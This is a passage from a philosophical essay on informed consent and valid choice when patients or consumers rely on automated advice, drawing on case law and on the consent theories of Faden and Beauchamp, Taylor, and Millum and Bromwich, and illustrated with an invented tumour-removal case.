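# Valid Choice and Informed Consent When People Rely on Automated Advice

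## What makes a choice valid, and the ways a machine's advice can enter it

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, knowing the relevant facts, for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Medicine has taken the idea furthest. The Hippocratic writings advised physicians to hide most things from the sick, and "doctor knows best" remained the rule until the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how an ethic that puts patients in charge of their own care then replaced it. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the Nazi medical experiments, helped bring about this change by making the voluntary consent of human subjects essential.

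Many people who now give such permission rely on automated advice, meaning a recommendation, estimate or ranking that a computer system produces and that someone uses in a decision, whether it reaches them directly or through a professional. People also act on automated advice when nobody needs their permission, such as when they invest or change jobs.

An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. A 60-year-old woman has a small tumour. A program estimates a 12% chance that it will spread within ten years if her doctors watch it, and a 4% chance if they remove it. Removal causes lasting harm in 15% of patients. The program recommends removal, her doctor passes this on, and she agrees without further questions.

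The woman and her figures are invented, but researchers have built programs of roughly this kind. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, review models that estimate a patient's risk of complications, recurrence or death around surgery, including a set of models tested on 111,888 operations. They warn that such an estimate does not identify the best treatment, or even the effect of treatment on the individual. In old records, patients who had surgery may have done better only because surgeons chose to operate on the fitter ones, and a model can learn that pattern. If the woman's figures are free of this fault, removal would prevent eight spreads among a hundred women like her and leave fifteen with lasting harm. The recommendation to remove therefore rests on a judgment about how much worse a spread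 is than the harm, which the percentages do not include.

### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who cuts a patient without her consent commits battery. Once she agrees, the same incision is lawful, even though no physical fact has changed (Wells 2026, *Contentment is not consent*). Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes the best-known statement of this point, in which the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd says that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

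Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, compare it with promising. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport takes on a new duty. Someone who consents to a visitor entering her home gives up a right against him, releasing him from his duty to stay out. The release covers only the act she agreed to, under the description she agreed to. A patient who consents to the removal of a tumour has not consented to the removal of anything else that looks suspicious.

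The power of consent also has limits. Nobody can make it permissible for others to enslave her, or to play Russian roulette with her, by agreeing to it. Segal and Wendler set out two accounts of where the power comes from. On the first, people have it because it is in their interests to control how others deal with them, and since people make mistakes, a limited power serves them better than an unlimited one. On the second, the power is part of being an autonomous agent. The accounts give different reasons for caring about a flawed decision. Under the first, the issue is what sort of power is good for fallible people to have, and under the second, it is whether the person was really the one deciding.

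Valid consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. It involves two parties, a consent-giver whose permission is needed and a consent-seeker who asks for it. An investment often has no consent-seeker. A man who moves his savings into a fund because a website recommended it has to instruct the website, but nobody is seeking his permission to do something to him. We can still ask whether his choice was autonomous, meaning his own, though accounts differ on what that requires. It is also less clear whom he can blame if he misread the risk. The surgeon owes the woman an explanation because he wants to operate on her, but the website's operator owes the man one only if it has taken on the role of an adviser or has a legal duty to explain.

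In medicine too, a decision can be valid without being autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because of a simple factual mistake, when there is no time to correct it. His refusal is uninformed and so hardly autonomous, yet doctors may not operate on him by force. A refusal can bind others on weaker grounds than consent can. The main theories of consent disagree about how far consent can fall short of full autonomy and still be valid.

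### The usual conditions

Segal and Wendler report that bioethicists mostly agree that consent is valid when the person is competent, has the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily and communicates her agreement. These conditions owe much to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose theory of autonomous authorisation helped make autonomy their standard justification.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A patient delirious with fever who nods at whatever the surgeon proposes lacks it. Disclosure is what the person seeking consent must tell the person giving it, and it fails when the surgeon leaves out that the operation can paralyse. Understanding is what the person giving consent must grasp. A volunteer in a drug trial lacks it if she has read that some participants get a placebo but still believes she is certain to get the drug.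 Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, manipulation and other controlling influence. A man who gives up a kidney because his family threatens to disown him does not have it. Finally, there must be an act of authorisation. This is missing when a patient hears the options, says she will think about it, and finds that the hospital has booked the operation anyway.

Each of these conditions involves some dispute, and capacity has recently produced a sharp one. In 2026 Britain's highest court held that an adult who lacks the capacity to decide about her care arrangements can still validly consent to confinement, for the purposes of the human right to liberty, by showing that she is content with it. Wells calls this a category error. He argues that contentment is a state of mind, whereas consent is the act of communicating a decision, which requires the capacity to make it. The ruling concerns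 confinement and does not change the rules on surgery, but the distinction between contentment and consent also applies to automated advice. A user who seems happy with what a program arranged for her has not necessarily agreed to it.

A small act can be enough to give consent. Pope's *Informed Consent* (2025) notes that a patient who holds out her arm for a routine blood test has implied her consent, whereas invasive or risky procedures always require express consent. The Council of Europe's *Informed Consent, Autonomy and Decision-Making* explains that a patient can withdraw consent at any time under the Oviedo Convention, the European treaty on human rights and biomedicine.

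Voluntariness is harder to define. Most philosophers define coercion narrowly, as threatening to leave someone much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, if she refuses. Medical ethicists commonly also treat consent as doubtful if a patient has reason to fear that her care will suffer if she declines, even if nobody has said so. Milder steering is even more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis to make the whole sound better. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* takes up the philosopher David Owens's proposal that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the person consenting. On this proposal, the validity of consent depends less on how strong the influence was than on whether the influencer had any right to use it. Steering someone's decision by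 a means one has no right to use is illegitimate control, which includes keeping quiet about a known risk.

These conditions can be met to different degrees. The case for strict consent grows with the risk of the intervention, its effect on the person's life, and how much the decision depends on contested values. All three are high for an operation that may prevent cancer from spreading but may also do permanent damage.

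The woman in the invented case clearly satisfies some of the conditions. Nothing suggests that she lacks capacity, nobody has threatened her, and she said yes. It is unclear how much anyone told her and how much of it she took in. On Pope's account, a patient must understand her condition and its likely course without treatment; the harms, benefits and burdens of each treatment that might help; usually the clinician's opinion about which is best; and the uncertainties in all of these. From the facts given, we can be sure only that she heard the clinician's opinion.

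### What counts as material information

No doctor can tell a patient everything, so the duty to disclose covers only material information, meaning information that would matter to the decision. Law and ethics have three standards for what is material, which differ in whose judgment counts.

Under the professional standard, a doctor must mention what doctors customarily mention. In Britain this was the Bolam test, which protects a doctor whose conduct a responsible body of medical opinion would accept. The standard is easy to apply and lets the profession decide how much to tell patients. If surgeons in the woman's hospital rarely mention the 15% risk of harm, her doctor need not mention it either.

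A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that approach in 1972, in *Canterbury v Spence*. A young man had undergone a back operation that carries about a 1% risk of paralysis, and he said the surgeon had not warned him of any danger. The judges reasoned that the duty to disclose comes from the patient's right to decide, so professional custom cannot set its limits. They did not require "full" disclosure, which they thought unrealistic. They accepted that ideally a doctor would disclose whatever the particular patient would think significant, but held that doctors should not have to guess what that is. They settled on the reasonable-person standard: a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know that situation. *Health Law* (2014), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal,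 counted 23 states and the District of Columbia that had by then adopted a patient-based standard.

The individual standard goes further and asks what this patient would find relevant given her own values, even unusual ones. The Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* shows why a court might want this standard. The patient was already blind in one eye, the treatment carried a risk of blindness in the other, and she had asked anxiously about risks. She could not reasonably discount a danger that most patients might.

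The leading British decision, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015), combines the last two standards. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this patient would. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Women in her condition face a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk, because women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The lower courts had focused on the very small chance of grave injury to the baby, which the Supreme Court thought was a mistake. Obstructed birth is itself an emergency that seriously endangers the mother, and a caesarean would have avoided it at very little risk. The judges wrote that materiality "cannot be reduced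 to percentages". It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and what alternatives she has.

The woman's 15% is therefore only part of the answer. If the lasting harm were weakness in one hand, it would matter more to a working violinist than to most people, and a doctor who knew her occupation would have to take that into account. A recommendation calculated from averages would not reflect her occupation unless somebody had entered it.

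The patient's silence does not excuse the doctor. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a person may decide not to hear about risks, and that a doctor need not press them on someone who makes this clear. Agreeing without asking questions does not amount to such a decision. The judges also quoted with approval an Australian warning against abandoning the particular-patient test merely because the patient failed to ask. A signed form would not help the doctor much either, since the doctor has to hold a conversation that leaves the patient able to decide.

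Part of the professional standard survives in Britain. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* reports that in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the same court ruled that responsible medical opinion still settles which alternative treatments are reasonable and so need discussion. Whether the woman must hear about watching the tumour therefore depends first on whether doctors consider it reasonable. If a program's rankings lead doctors to stop thinking of watching as a serious option, their duty to mention it may shrink, and patients will seldom see that influence.

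### What "consent to medical AI" can mean

Koliou and colleagues point out that people use the phrase for three separate issues. The first is consent to the treatment, here the removal of the tumour. The second is whether the program's role is material to that consent, so that the woman ought to know that a computer produced the estimate or recommendation. The third is whether the hospital may lawfully process her health data, by feeding her scans into the program or by using them to train the next version.

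Consent to data use is easily mistaken for consent to treatment. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* notes that a patient who lets developers reuse her dental images and records to build software has not thereby agreed to let the resulting tools guide her own treatment. Her agreement also doesn't show whether she understood the operation. Data protection has its own body of law, while the dispute over what makes a choice valid concerns the treatment and whether the program's role is relevant.

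Koliou and colleagues grade that role in five levels, from software that edits a leaflet behind the scenes, through fixed patient information and chatbots that explain approved material, to programs that predict an individual's outcome and programs that influence the choice of treatment. They classify each system by the most influential function in use. The woman's program would be at the fifth level, because it recommends as well as predicts. They developed the scale by discussing the literature among themselves, and no one has yet tested whether different raters would classify real systems alike, so it is better used to sort cases than to measure risk.

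### How the advice reaches the decision

The woman heard the recommendation from her doctor. It could have reached her in other ways, and the route affects who can explain, question or stop it.

A patient facing an operation might ask a chatbot about it at home. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that conversational systems now support decisions in medicine, law and life planning. Most research on advice from AI has studied a single prediction that the user accepts or overrides. A chatbot can also answer objections, compare alternatives and restate its position over many turns, which gives it more chances to persuade the user as well as to help them understand. A patient who relies on a chatbot may also have nobody with a duty to check whether she has understood. In a randomised British study that Koliou and colleagues describe, 87.6% of people who read about a consent process supported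 by AI judged the consent valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. Satisfaction was above 93% when the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon. These were reactions to a written scenario, and real patients might react differently.

When a professional passes on automated advice, their training can help them catch an error before it reaches the patient, but the advice can also change which options they consider proposing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one condition the AI named plans to avoid, and in half of the cases it wrongly warned against a good one. In those cases the share of participants' choices that went to the plans it had named fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The overall effect on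 decisions in that condition was small, and weaker than when the AI made positive suggestions. Even so, a patient whose doctor had read such a warning might never hear of the good plan. She may also not know that a program was involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which covers diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that health workers tell patients in plain language when a computer has analysed their data.

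A program's advice can also arrive as a preset default that nobody voices. The hospital's system might book every patient above some level of risk for removal unless she objects, much as a pension scheme might place new members in a fund that a program selected. Defenders of such arrangements speak of presumed consent, and hold that an easy way to opt out respects the person's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. If it means that people who stay silent have actually consented, the claim is usually false, since silence counts as agreement only where a convention makes it so. If it means that they would consent if asked, the claim may well be true, but it only predicts their choice and doesn't give permission. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a similar distinction in more formal terms, treating a default rule as evidence of who controls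 an outcome but not, by itself, as evidence that anyone agreed to it. A woman who turns up for an operation that the system booked may well consent to it at the hospital, but she consents only then, when refusing means cancelling something that already looks settled.

Finally, software can act for the person. An agent with a general instruction to look after someone's health or savings may book an operation or sell shares itself. The person's last decision may then be that instruction, which she could have given months before anyone knew she had a tumour.

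## First view: a valid choice must be understood and free of control

The usual conditions do not specify how much a person must understand, or how much influence she can be under, for her consent to be valid. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) gave an answer that later bioethicists have mostly adopted or argued against. The book treats informed consent as a kind of autonomous action. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to treat her or include her in research, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by others.

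### Authorising rather than going along

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp argue that the familiar list of disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity and consent describes what hospitals and courts ask for but does not define informed consent. A physician who needs a procedure may already know everything relevant, and she can then give informed consent without being told anything. On their view, disclosure matters because most patients would not understand without it.

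Authorising also takes more than compliance. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child complies but gives no permission. To authorise an act, a person must knowingly accept some responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out. Many patients may not know that they are doing this when they consent. In an American survey from the early 1980s, 21% of the public said they had no understanding of the term "informed consent", and one of the most popular answers was that it meant letting the doctor do whatever he thought necessary or best. *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports that only 26% of the physicians connected the term with a patient's permission or agreement.

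The definition sets no condition on who proposes the treatment. Faden and Beauchamp call it "a matter of indifference" where or how the proposal originates, as long as the patient authorises it autonomously. They were arguing against the idea that doctor and patient must reach the decision together, but the point applies equally to a proposal from a program. They even allow that a patient could autonomously authorise her doctor to make all her treatment decisions.

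### Degrees, thresholds and rules

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress explain why two of the three conditions come in degrees. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding can be more or less complete and a threat can be more or less severe. A choice can therefore be more or less autonomous, and somebody has to decide how much autonomy is enough. They reject full understanding as the standard because people hardly ever act with it. For the same reason, they don't require a person to have reflected on her desires and endorsed them, which would disqualify most of the choices we make in a supermarket, for example.

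They set the threshold according to the purpose of the decision, so having surgery, choosing a university and hiring an employee may each require a different amount of understanding. They admit that the line can look arbitrary. Two hospitals could both accept the theory and still disagree about whether a patient who remembers only "some risk of lasting harm" has understood enough.

Faden and Beauchamp separate two meanings of "informed consent". One is the autonomous authorisation described above. The other, which they call effective consent, is an approval that satisfies an institution's rules. Hospitals and courts need this second kind because it is easier to check. Either kind of consent can occur without the other. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her injured twin after years of thinking about what she would do in such a situation. Her choice is autonomous,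 but her consent is not effective because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. Consent could be effective without being autonomous under a North Carolina statute they describe, which treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. The statute also allowed a patient whom nobody had informed to count as consenting if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

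Faden and Beauchamp hold that autonomous authorisation should be the benchmark for consent rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if more people end up authorising autonomously, if fewer autonomous people fail the formal test, and if fewer non-autonomous people pass it. But rule-makers also have to consider what they can fairly demand of staff and how delay affects patients, so they accept that justified rules may depart a long way from the benchmark. They put the burden of proof on whoever defends the departure. A hospital that records a click beneath a program's recommendation may comply with its rules without knowing whether the patient authorised anything.

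### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

The condition about control depends on a distinction between three ways one person can influence another. Persuasion means moving someone by reasons and argument, and Faden and Beauchamp consider it always compatible with autonomy. Coercion means moving someone by a threat that is severe, credible and irresistible, and it always defeats autonomy. Manipulation covers everything in between, including offers and threats the person could resist, lies, omissions, slanted presentation, flattery and appeals to guilt. A manipulated choice can still be autonomous, depending on how easily the person could have resisted and how badly the influence damaged her understanding.

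On this account, influence counts as control only if somebody intends it. A patient whose only hope is a disfiguring operation is under enormous pressure, but nobody coerces her merely by telling her that. If unintended pressure counted as control, serious illness would make consent impossible for the people who most need treatment. The woman's fear of cancer does not count as control, although a doctor who deliberately exploited it might be manipulating her.

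Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, calls this the predominant classification in bioethics and criticises it. She argues that the middle category is too wide, because it counts as manipulators a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his wife at the end of a bad day. The test of resistance also fails for influences that people don't notice. If a doctor gives an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate to win the patient's agreement, the patient doesn't know that the wording is steering her, so she feels no pressure to resist. Blumenthal-Barby would ask instead whether the influence blocks options or makes them burdensome, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what she would think of it if she did. The answer also depends on the relationship, since a patient can expect more openness from her doctor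 than from a stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent but agree far less on which influences are manipulative.

This objection is especially strong for automated advice. The woman's program could truthfully describe removal in several ways: it lowers the chance of spread from 12% to 4%, it raises the chance of avoiding spread from 88% to 96%, or it cuts the risk by two-thirds. The last sounds the most impressive but is the least useful, because she can't tell from it how large the risk was to begin with. If a company chose that wording because it leads more patients to agree to surgery, the company is manipulating her through the program. If the wording is an accident of how engineers built the system, nobody intended to influence her, and Faden and Beauchamp would find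 no control, even though her situation is the same. On their account, the accidental case has to count as a failure of understanding. So when the adviser is a machine, the understanding condition has to rule out many of the choices that the control condition would rule out between people.

### Pugh on rational belief

A person can understand the facts and still reason badly from them. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, gives rationality a central place in autonomy. On his account, a theory of autonomy with too demanding a standard denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, while one with too lax a standard protects harmful decisions that are not really autonomous.

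Pugh argues that English law has not settled whether a valid choice must be rational. Lord Donaldson held that a competent patient may choose for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Yet in a later case a judge found that a woman with anorexia lacked the capacity to refuse treatment, because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. Some theorists object that tying autonomy to rationality at all is elitist, but Pugh thinks one conception of rationality can meet that objection.

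His account has two parts, one about deciding and one about being able to carry out the decision. The first concerns whether the person holds the beliefs behind her decision rationally, in response to her evidence, while the truth of those beliefs matters for the second. Suppose the program's 12% is badly wrong, and the woman, who has no way to know this, relies on it. Her belief is false but reasonable, so the decision can still be her own, although the operation may not get her what she wanted. If she believes that computers never make mistakes, after her doctor has carefully explained that this one does, the fault lies in her deciding. Most errors in automated advice will lead to false but reasonable beliefs, at least when the person had good reason to trust the source.

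### What the woman would have to understand

Under Faden and Beauchamp's understanding condition, a person must understand both that she is authorising something and what she is authorising. Millum and Bromwich, who reject the view, read the second requirement in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) as covering every true proposition that the person would consider relevant to her decision. To keep this standard achievable, they suggest that an adequate understanding of risks might mean knowing roughly how large and how likely the most common and most serious harms are.

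On that standard, the woman must know that saying yes permits the surgeon to operate and that she could refuse. She must know that she could choose watching instead, and that the tumour would then probably not spread within ten years. She must also know that removal lowers the risk without eliminating it and leaves about one patient in seven with lasting harm, and she must be able to picture that harm. She does not need to know the exact percentages.

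As far as we know, the woman has heard only the recommendation. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. They say the signature may be an act of trust that autonomously authorises the physician to proceed, but it does not autonomously authorise the procedure, because the patient lacks material information. The woman's agreement looks much like that signature. Beauchamp and Childress also think that a person can autonomously choose to follow medical authority, so she could have told her doctor to do whatever he and the program thought best. But she only agreed and asked nothing, which does not show that she knew she was handing over the decision.

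By the test of what she would consider relevant, she almost certainly doesn't need to understand the mathematics behind the program's reasoning. But she might well care whether the developers used records from patients like her, since this affects how far she can trust the 12%. She might care even more about how the program got from its estimates to a recommendation.

### Advice that nobody can explain

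Some programs cannot supply that last piece of information, even to their makers. Suppose the woman learns all the facts listed above and still chooses removal over watching mainly because the program recommended it. Neither she nor her doctor can find out how the program weighed the risk of the tumour spreading against the risk of lasting harm. A patient who relies on a human doctor can ask for his reasons, and the answer may reveal that he assumed she could not bear to live with an untreated tumour, or that he didn't know she plays the violin. With an opaque program, she has no way to discover such a mismatch. She may understand the operation without understanding why it is the better option for her, and that seems to be among the most important things a person deciding about surgery ought to understand.

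The usual reply is that people validly consent to drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics for well over a century without a settled account of how they work, and few of us think that every patient's consent was invalid. Patients need to know how likely a drug is to work and what it may do to them, and doctors can learn both from its record without knowing how it works. Millum and Bromwich think consent can be valid even when nobody knows some of the risks, as often happens in medical research, provided nobody is hiding them.

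The comparison works well for the program's estimates. If researchers follow a thousand patients to whom the program gave a 12% chance of spread, and the tumour spreads in about 120 of them, the woman has the same kind of reason to trust the figure as she has to trust the anaesthetic. She would still need separate evidence that removal causes the improvement. The comparison is much weaker for the recommendation. A drug's record shows how often it causes harm, and the patient can then judge how bad that harm would be for her. The program's recommendation already depends on such a judgment, and no follow-up study could show that the judgment is right for a woman with different priorities.

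The program's opacity therefore prevents her from understanding her choice only if she relies on the program to weigh the two risks for her. If she knows the figures and decides for herself that she would rather risk lasting harm than a spread, how the program reached its advice no longer matters to her choice.

### What trial participants actually understand

All this assumes that patients can grasp the central facts once someone explains them, and research on clinical trials gives reason to doubt it. Millum and Bromwich cite a study by Joffe and colleagues (2001) of US cancer patients taking part in a range of trials. Only about three in ten knew that the treatment in their trial had not been proven the best for their type of cancer, while 29% wrongly agreed that it had and 40% were unsure. The study also found that 64% failed to identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard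 treatment. Both facts are basic to understanding a trial, which researchers run because they do not yet know whether the treatment is better.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that many of these people did not give valid consent. Millum and Bromwich observe that almost nobody has reacted as if this were true, though most ethicists regard research on competent adults without valid consent as a serious wrong. They describe a later study by Beskow and Weinfurt of research biobanks, which store people's samples for future studies. At least 70% of an expert panel agreed on the facts a person must understand to give valid consent. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were then unwilling to exclude people who had missed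 them, so agreement fell below 70%.

One reply open to Faden and Beauchamp is that they require only substantial understanding. In 1986 they wrote that substantially autonomous authorisations were possible in many medical and research settings, and that professionals were already obtaining them in many settings. People who forget minor side effects can still meet this modest threshold. It is harder to see how someone who thinks an experimental treatment is proven could meet it, so on this point the trial data count against Faden and Beauchamp's optimism.

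They can also distinguish autonomous consent from effective consent. The participants signed the forms and the researchers presumably followed the rules, so the consent was effective. The data would then show that too many people satisfy the rules without authorising autonomously, which is the kind of defect the benchmark should expose. This reply is consistent, but it implies that researchers have been proceeding without the consent that matters morally.

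Another reply is that whether a mistake matters depends on what each person would consider relevant. A participant who joined chiefly to help future patients might have joined whatever she believed about the treatment, so her mistake might not have been material to her. The study's percentages don't show how many participants were like that. I would not expect this reply to show that most of the mistaken participants gave valid consent, since believing that a treatment is proven best is an obvious reason to want it.

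The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a patient who receives a fair and simple explanation but, through her own neglect, does not understand it. Defenders of autonomy can say that the professional should explain again or, in research, recruit someone else. Or they can say that a real opportunity to decide autonomously is enough. The second answer gives up the requirement that the person actually understand. The first keeps it but, judging by the biobank results, would exclude many willing people.

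The view therefore invalidates much of the consent that medical research relies on, unless its defenders lower the standard considerably. Some critics take this as a reason to abandon the view. Keren and Lev (2022), in *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance*, write that recent criticism has focused on the mismatch between the standard account and common intuitions about treatment under partial knowledge. Millum and Bromwich argue that disclosure and understanding have separate grounds.

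Joffe and colleagues studied trials, and a patient considering ordinary surgery has no experiment to misunderstand. But the woman could easily make a similar mistake by hearing "the program recommends removal" and believing that science has shown removal to be best for her.

### Taylor's separation of consent from autonomy

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, accepts that ignorance can defeat consent but denies that it makes a choice any less the person's own. He rejects the claim that people lose autonomy when they are ignorant of a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed their decision. He imagines Seamus, who knows raccoons only from cartoons, believes they are a few inches long, and calls the police when he sees some of normal size. Seamus would not have called had he known their real size. Taylor argues that the choice was still Seamus's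 own, because whether he directed his action depends on facts about him, not on facts about raccoons.

Taylor adds that the existence of a better option can also be a deal-breaker. If ignorance of deal-breakers reduced autonomy, nobody who overlooked a better option would be fully autonomous. Someone who buys a branded medicine without knowing that her insurance would pay for an identical generic has surely still made her own choice.

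Taylor holds that one person compromises another's autonomy by setting out to control their decision and succeeding. He compares doctors whose patient refuses any drug with sexual side effects. One doctor lies about the side effects to get the patient to take the drug. Another passes on a list that happens to omit them. He is too lazy to correct it but would answer truthfully if asked. The patient is equally ignorant in both cases, but only the doctor who lies takes control of his decision.

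Consent requires more than self-direction. Taylor describes a woman whose religion forbids intentionally cutting the skin, and who agrees to a lung biopsy believing it involves only a tube down the throat. She directed herself throughout, but she did not consent to the incision. Taylor concludes that concern for consent, rather than for autonomy, justifies telling patients about their treatment.

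Part of the dispute is about which act to assess. Taylor looks at the biopsy patient's attempt to consent, which she directed herself. Faden and Beauchamp ask whether she autonomously authorised this procedure, and she didn't, because she had a different one in mind. They could accept most of what Taylor says about the attempt.

The two accounts disagree about whether consent requires knowing the alternatives. Taylor holds that ignorance of an alternative does not defeat consent, even when the person would have preferred it. If the woman's doctor never mentioned watching because the program's ranking had made him forget it, then on Taylor's account she has consented to removal and her autonomy is intact. Faden and Beauchamp would deny both, since she could hardly decide between options when she had heard of only one. Their answer seems better for surgery, where knowing the alternative may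 be the patient's main protection against an operation she would not have wanted.

Taylor's account is more persuasive where nobody needs the person's permission. If the man who moved his savings because a website recommended a fund badly misread the risk, his choice was not autonomous by Faden and Beauchamp's conditions for autonomous action. On Taylor's account, the choice was entirely his own unless someone behind the website deceived him to get him to make it.

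## Second view: honest disclosure matters more than full understanding

The philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum base a theory of valid consent on a contrast like the one between Taylor's lying doctor and his lazy one. They agree with Faden and Beauchamp that consent can fail for lack of information. But they deny that the person consenting must understand everything the person seeking consent is required to disclose. Research guidelines and most writers on consent assume that such understanding is necessary. The legal scholar Alexander Capron, for example, wrote that without comprehension, disclosure would be "pointless".

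### The risk nobody knows and the risk the researcher hides

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, compare two trials of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody else knows more. She tells the participant about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands this and agrees to take the drug. In the second trial, the researcher also knows about C but gives her participant the same information as in the first. He understands it equally well and also agrees. His consent seems invalid because the researcher hid C, while the first participant's consent seems valid.

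Bromwich and Millum look for the difference by elimination. Both participants are competent and understand the same facts, and nobody has threatened either of them. Neither knows about D, so neither has heard the whole truth. The remaining difference is that one researcher disclosed everything relevant she knew and the other did not. The researcher who hides C controls which facts her participant gets to weigh, much as a thief with a knife controls what happens to his victim's wallet. She has no right to do that, so her control is illegitimate and his consent is not voluntary. On this account, disclosure mainly serves to prevent such control, and understanding is a separate matter.

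Followers of Faden and Beauchamp could try to explain the two trials in terms of understanding instead. They could say that a participant must understand every fact that would bear on his decision, but that would make both consents invalid, along with nearly every consent to an experimental drug. They could require him to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This gives the right verdicts but doesn't explain them, because a participant who doesn't know about C is no better able to protect himself in one trial than in the other. Or they could require him to understand whatever he was able to find out. Millum and Bromwich answered that proposal in 2021 with a case in which the participant's acquaintance has just read an unpublished study and knows about C. The participant could have learned of C by asking the acquaintance, but it's hard to believe that this makes his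 consent invalid, or that the researcher should have told him something she had no way of knowing.

Suppose a doctor hides C from a patient who has already read about it elsewhere. The patient's consent seems valid, which might suggest that his understanding of C is what matters. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, reply that the doctor tries to control the patient but fails, because he already knows what she is hiding. She still wrongs him by treating him with disrespect.

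The argument shows convincingly that disclosure does more than produce understanding, but it shows less about how little understanding is enough. Both participants fully understand A and B and know that there may be other risks, so comparing them doesn't establish whether someone who had missed A would have given valid consent.

### Control without bad intentions

Bromwich and Millum call what the second researcher does "fraudulent disclosure." Someone seeking consent commits it when she voluntarily withholds or misrepresents something that she knows and has reason to think would sway the person she is asking, even if she has no bad motive. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity and left out the word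 "cancer" to avoid frightening people. Bromwich and Millum take his fear that the word would upset patients as evidence that he should have used it. The woman's doctor would make the same mistake if he kept quiet about the 15% risk of lasting harm to spare her the worry.

Someone seeking consent can also state every fact and still control the decision, for example by explaining a study in English to a person she knows speaks only Spanish. Medical jargon can have the same effect. Bromwich and Millum extend the point to misunderstandings that professionals know to be common. They imagine a Dr Singh, who learns at a conference that many trial participants confuse research with personal treatment but keeps recruiting her patients as before. Her knowledge gives her new power over their decisions, and if she ignores it she fails in her duty to disclose. Likewise, a surgeon who has learned that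 patients mistake a program's recommendation for scientific proof would have to correct that impression.

A person seeking consent owes the other person a fair opportunity to understand. Bromwich and Millum describe Dawn, who volunteers for an asthma study. She gets bored with a readable consent form after two minutes, goes back to watching television, and tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. If the researcher disclosed everything he should have, her consent may be valid, although she may have chosen badly.

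A hidden fact matters to validity only if it would have changed the decision. If the program's 12% should have been 11%, and the woman would have agreed anyway, then hiding the error wrongs her without invalidating her consent. Philosophers disagree about cases where the fact would have changed the decision, but only narrowly. Neil Manson holds that deception invalidates consent only when it concerns a strong objection, one that the person would still have had in somewhat different circumstances. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, reply that the deceiver has the same control either way, because the lie only has to work on the person as she actually is. If the woman would have refused at 11%, they would say that her consent is invalid even though the decision would have been close.

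### What she must be told and what she must understand

Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue that a consent-seeker must disclose information if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to be told it. If she is unsure what the person cares about, she should start with what people usually find relevant and then ask whether the person wants to know more.

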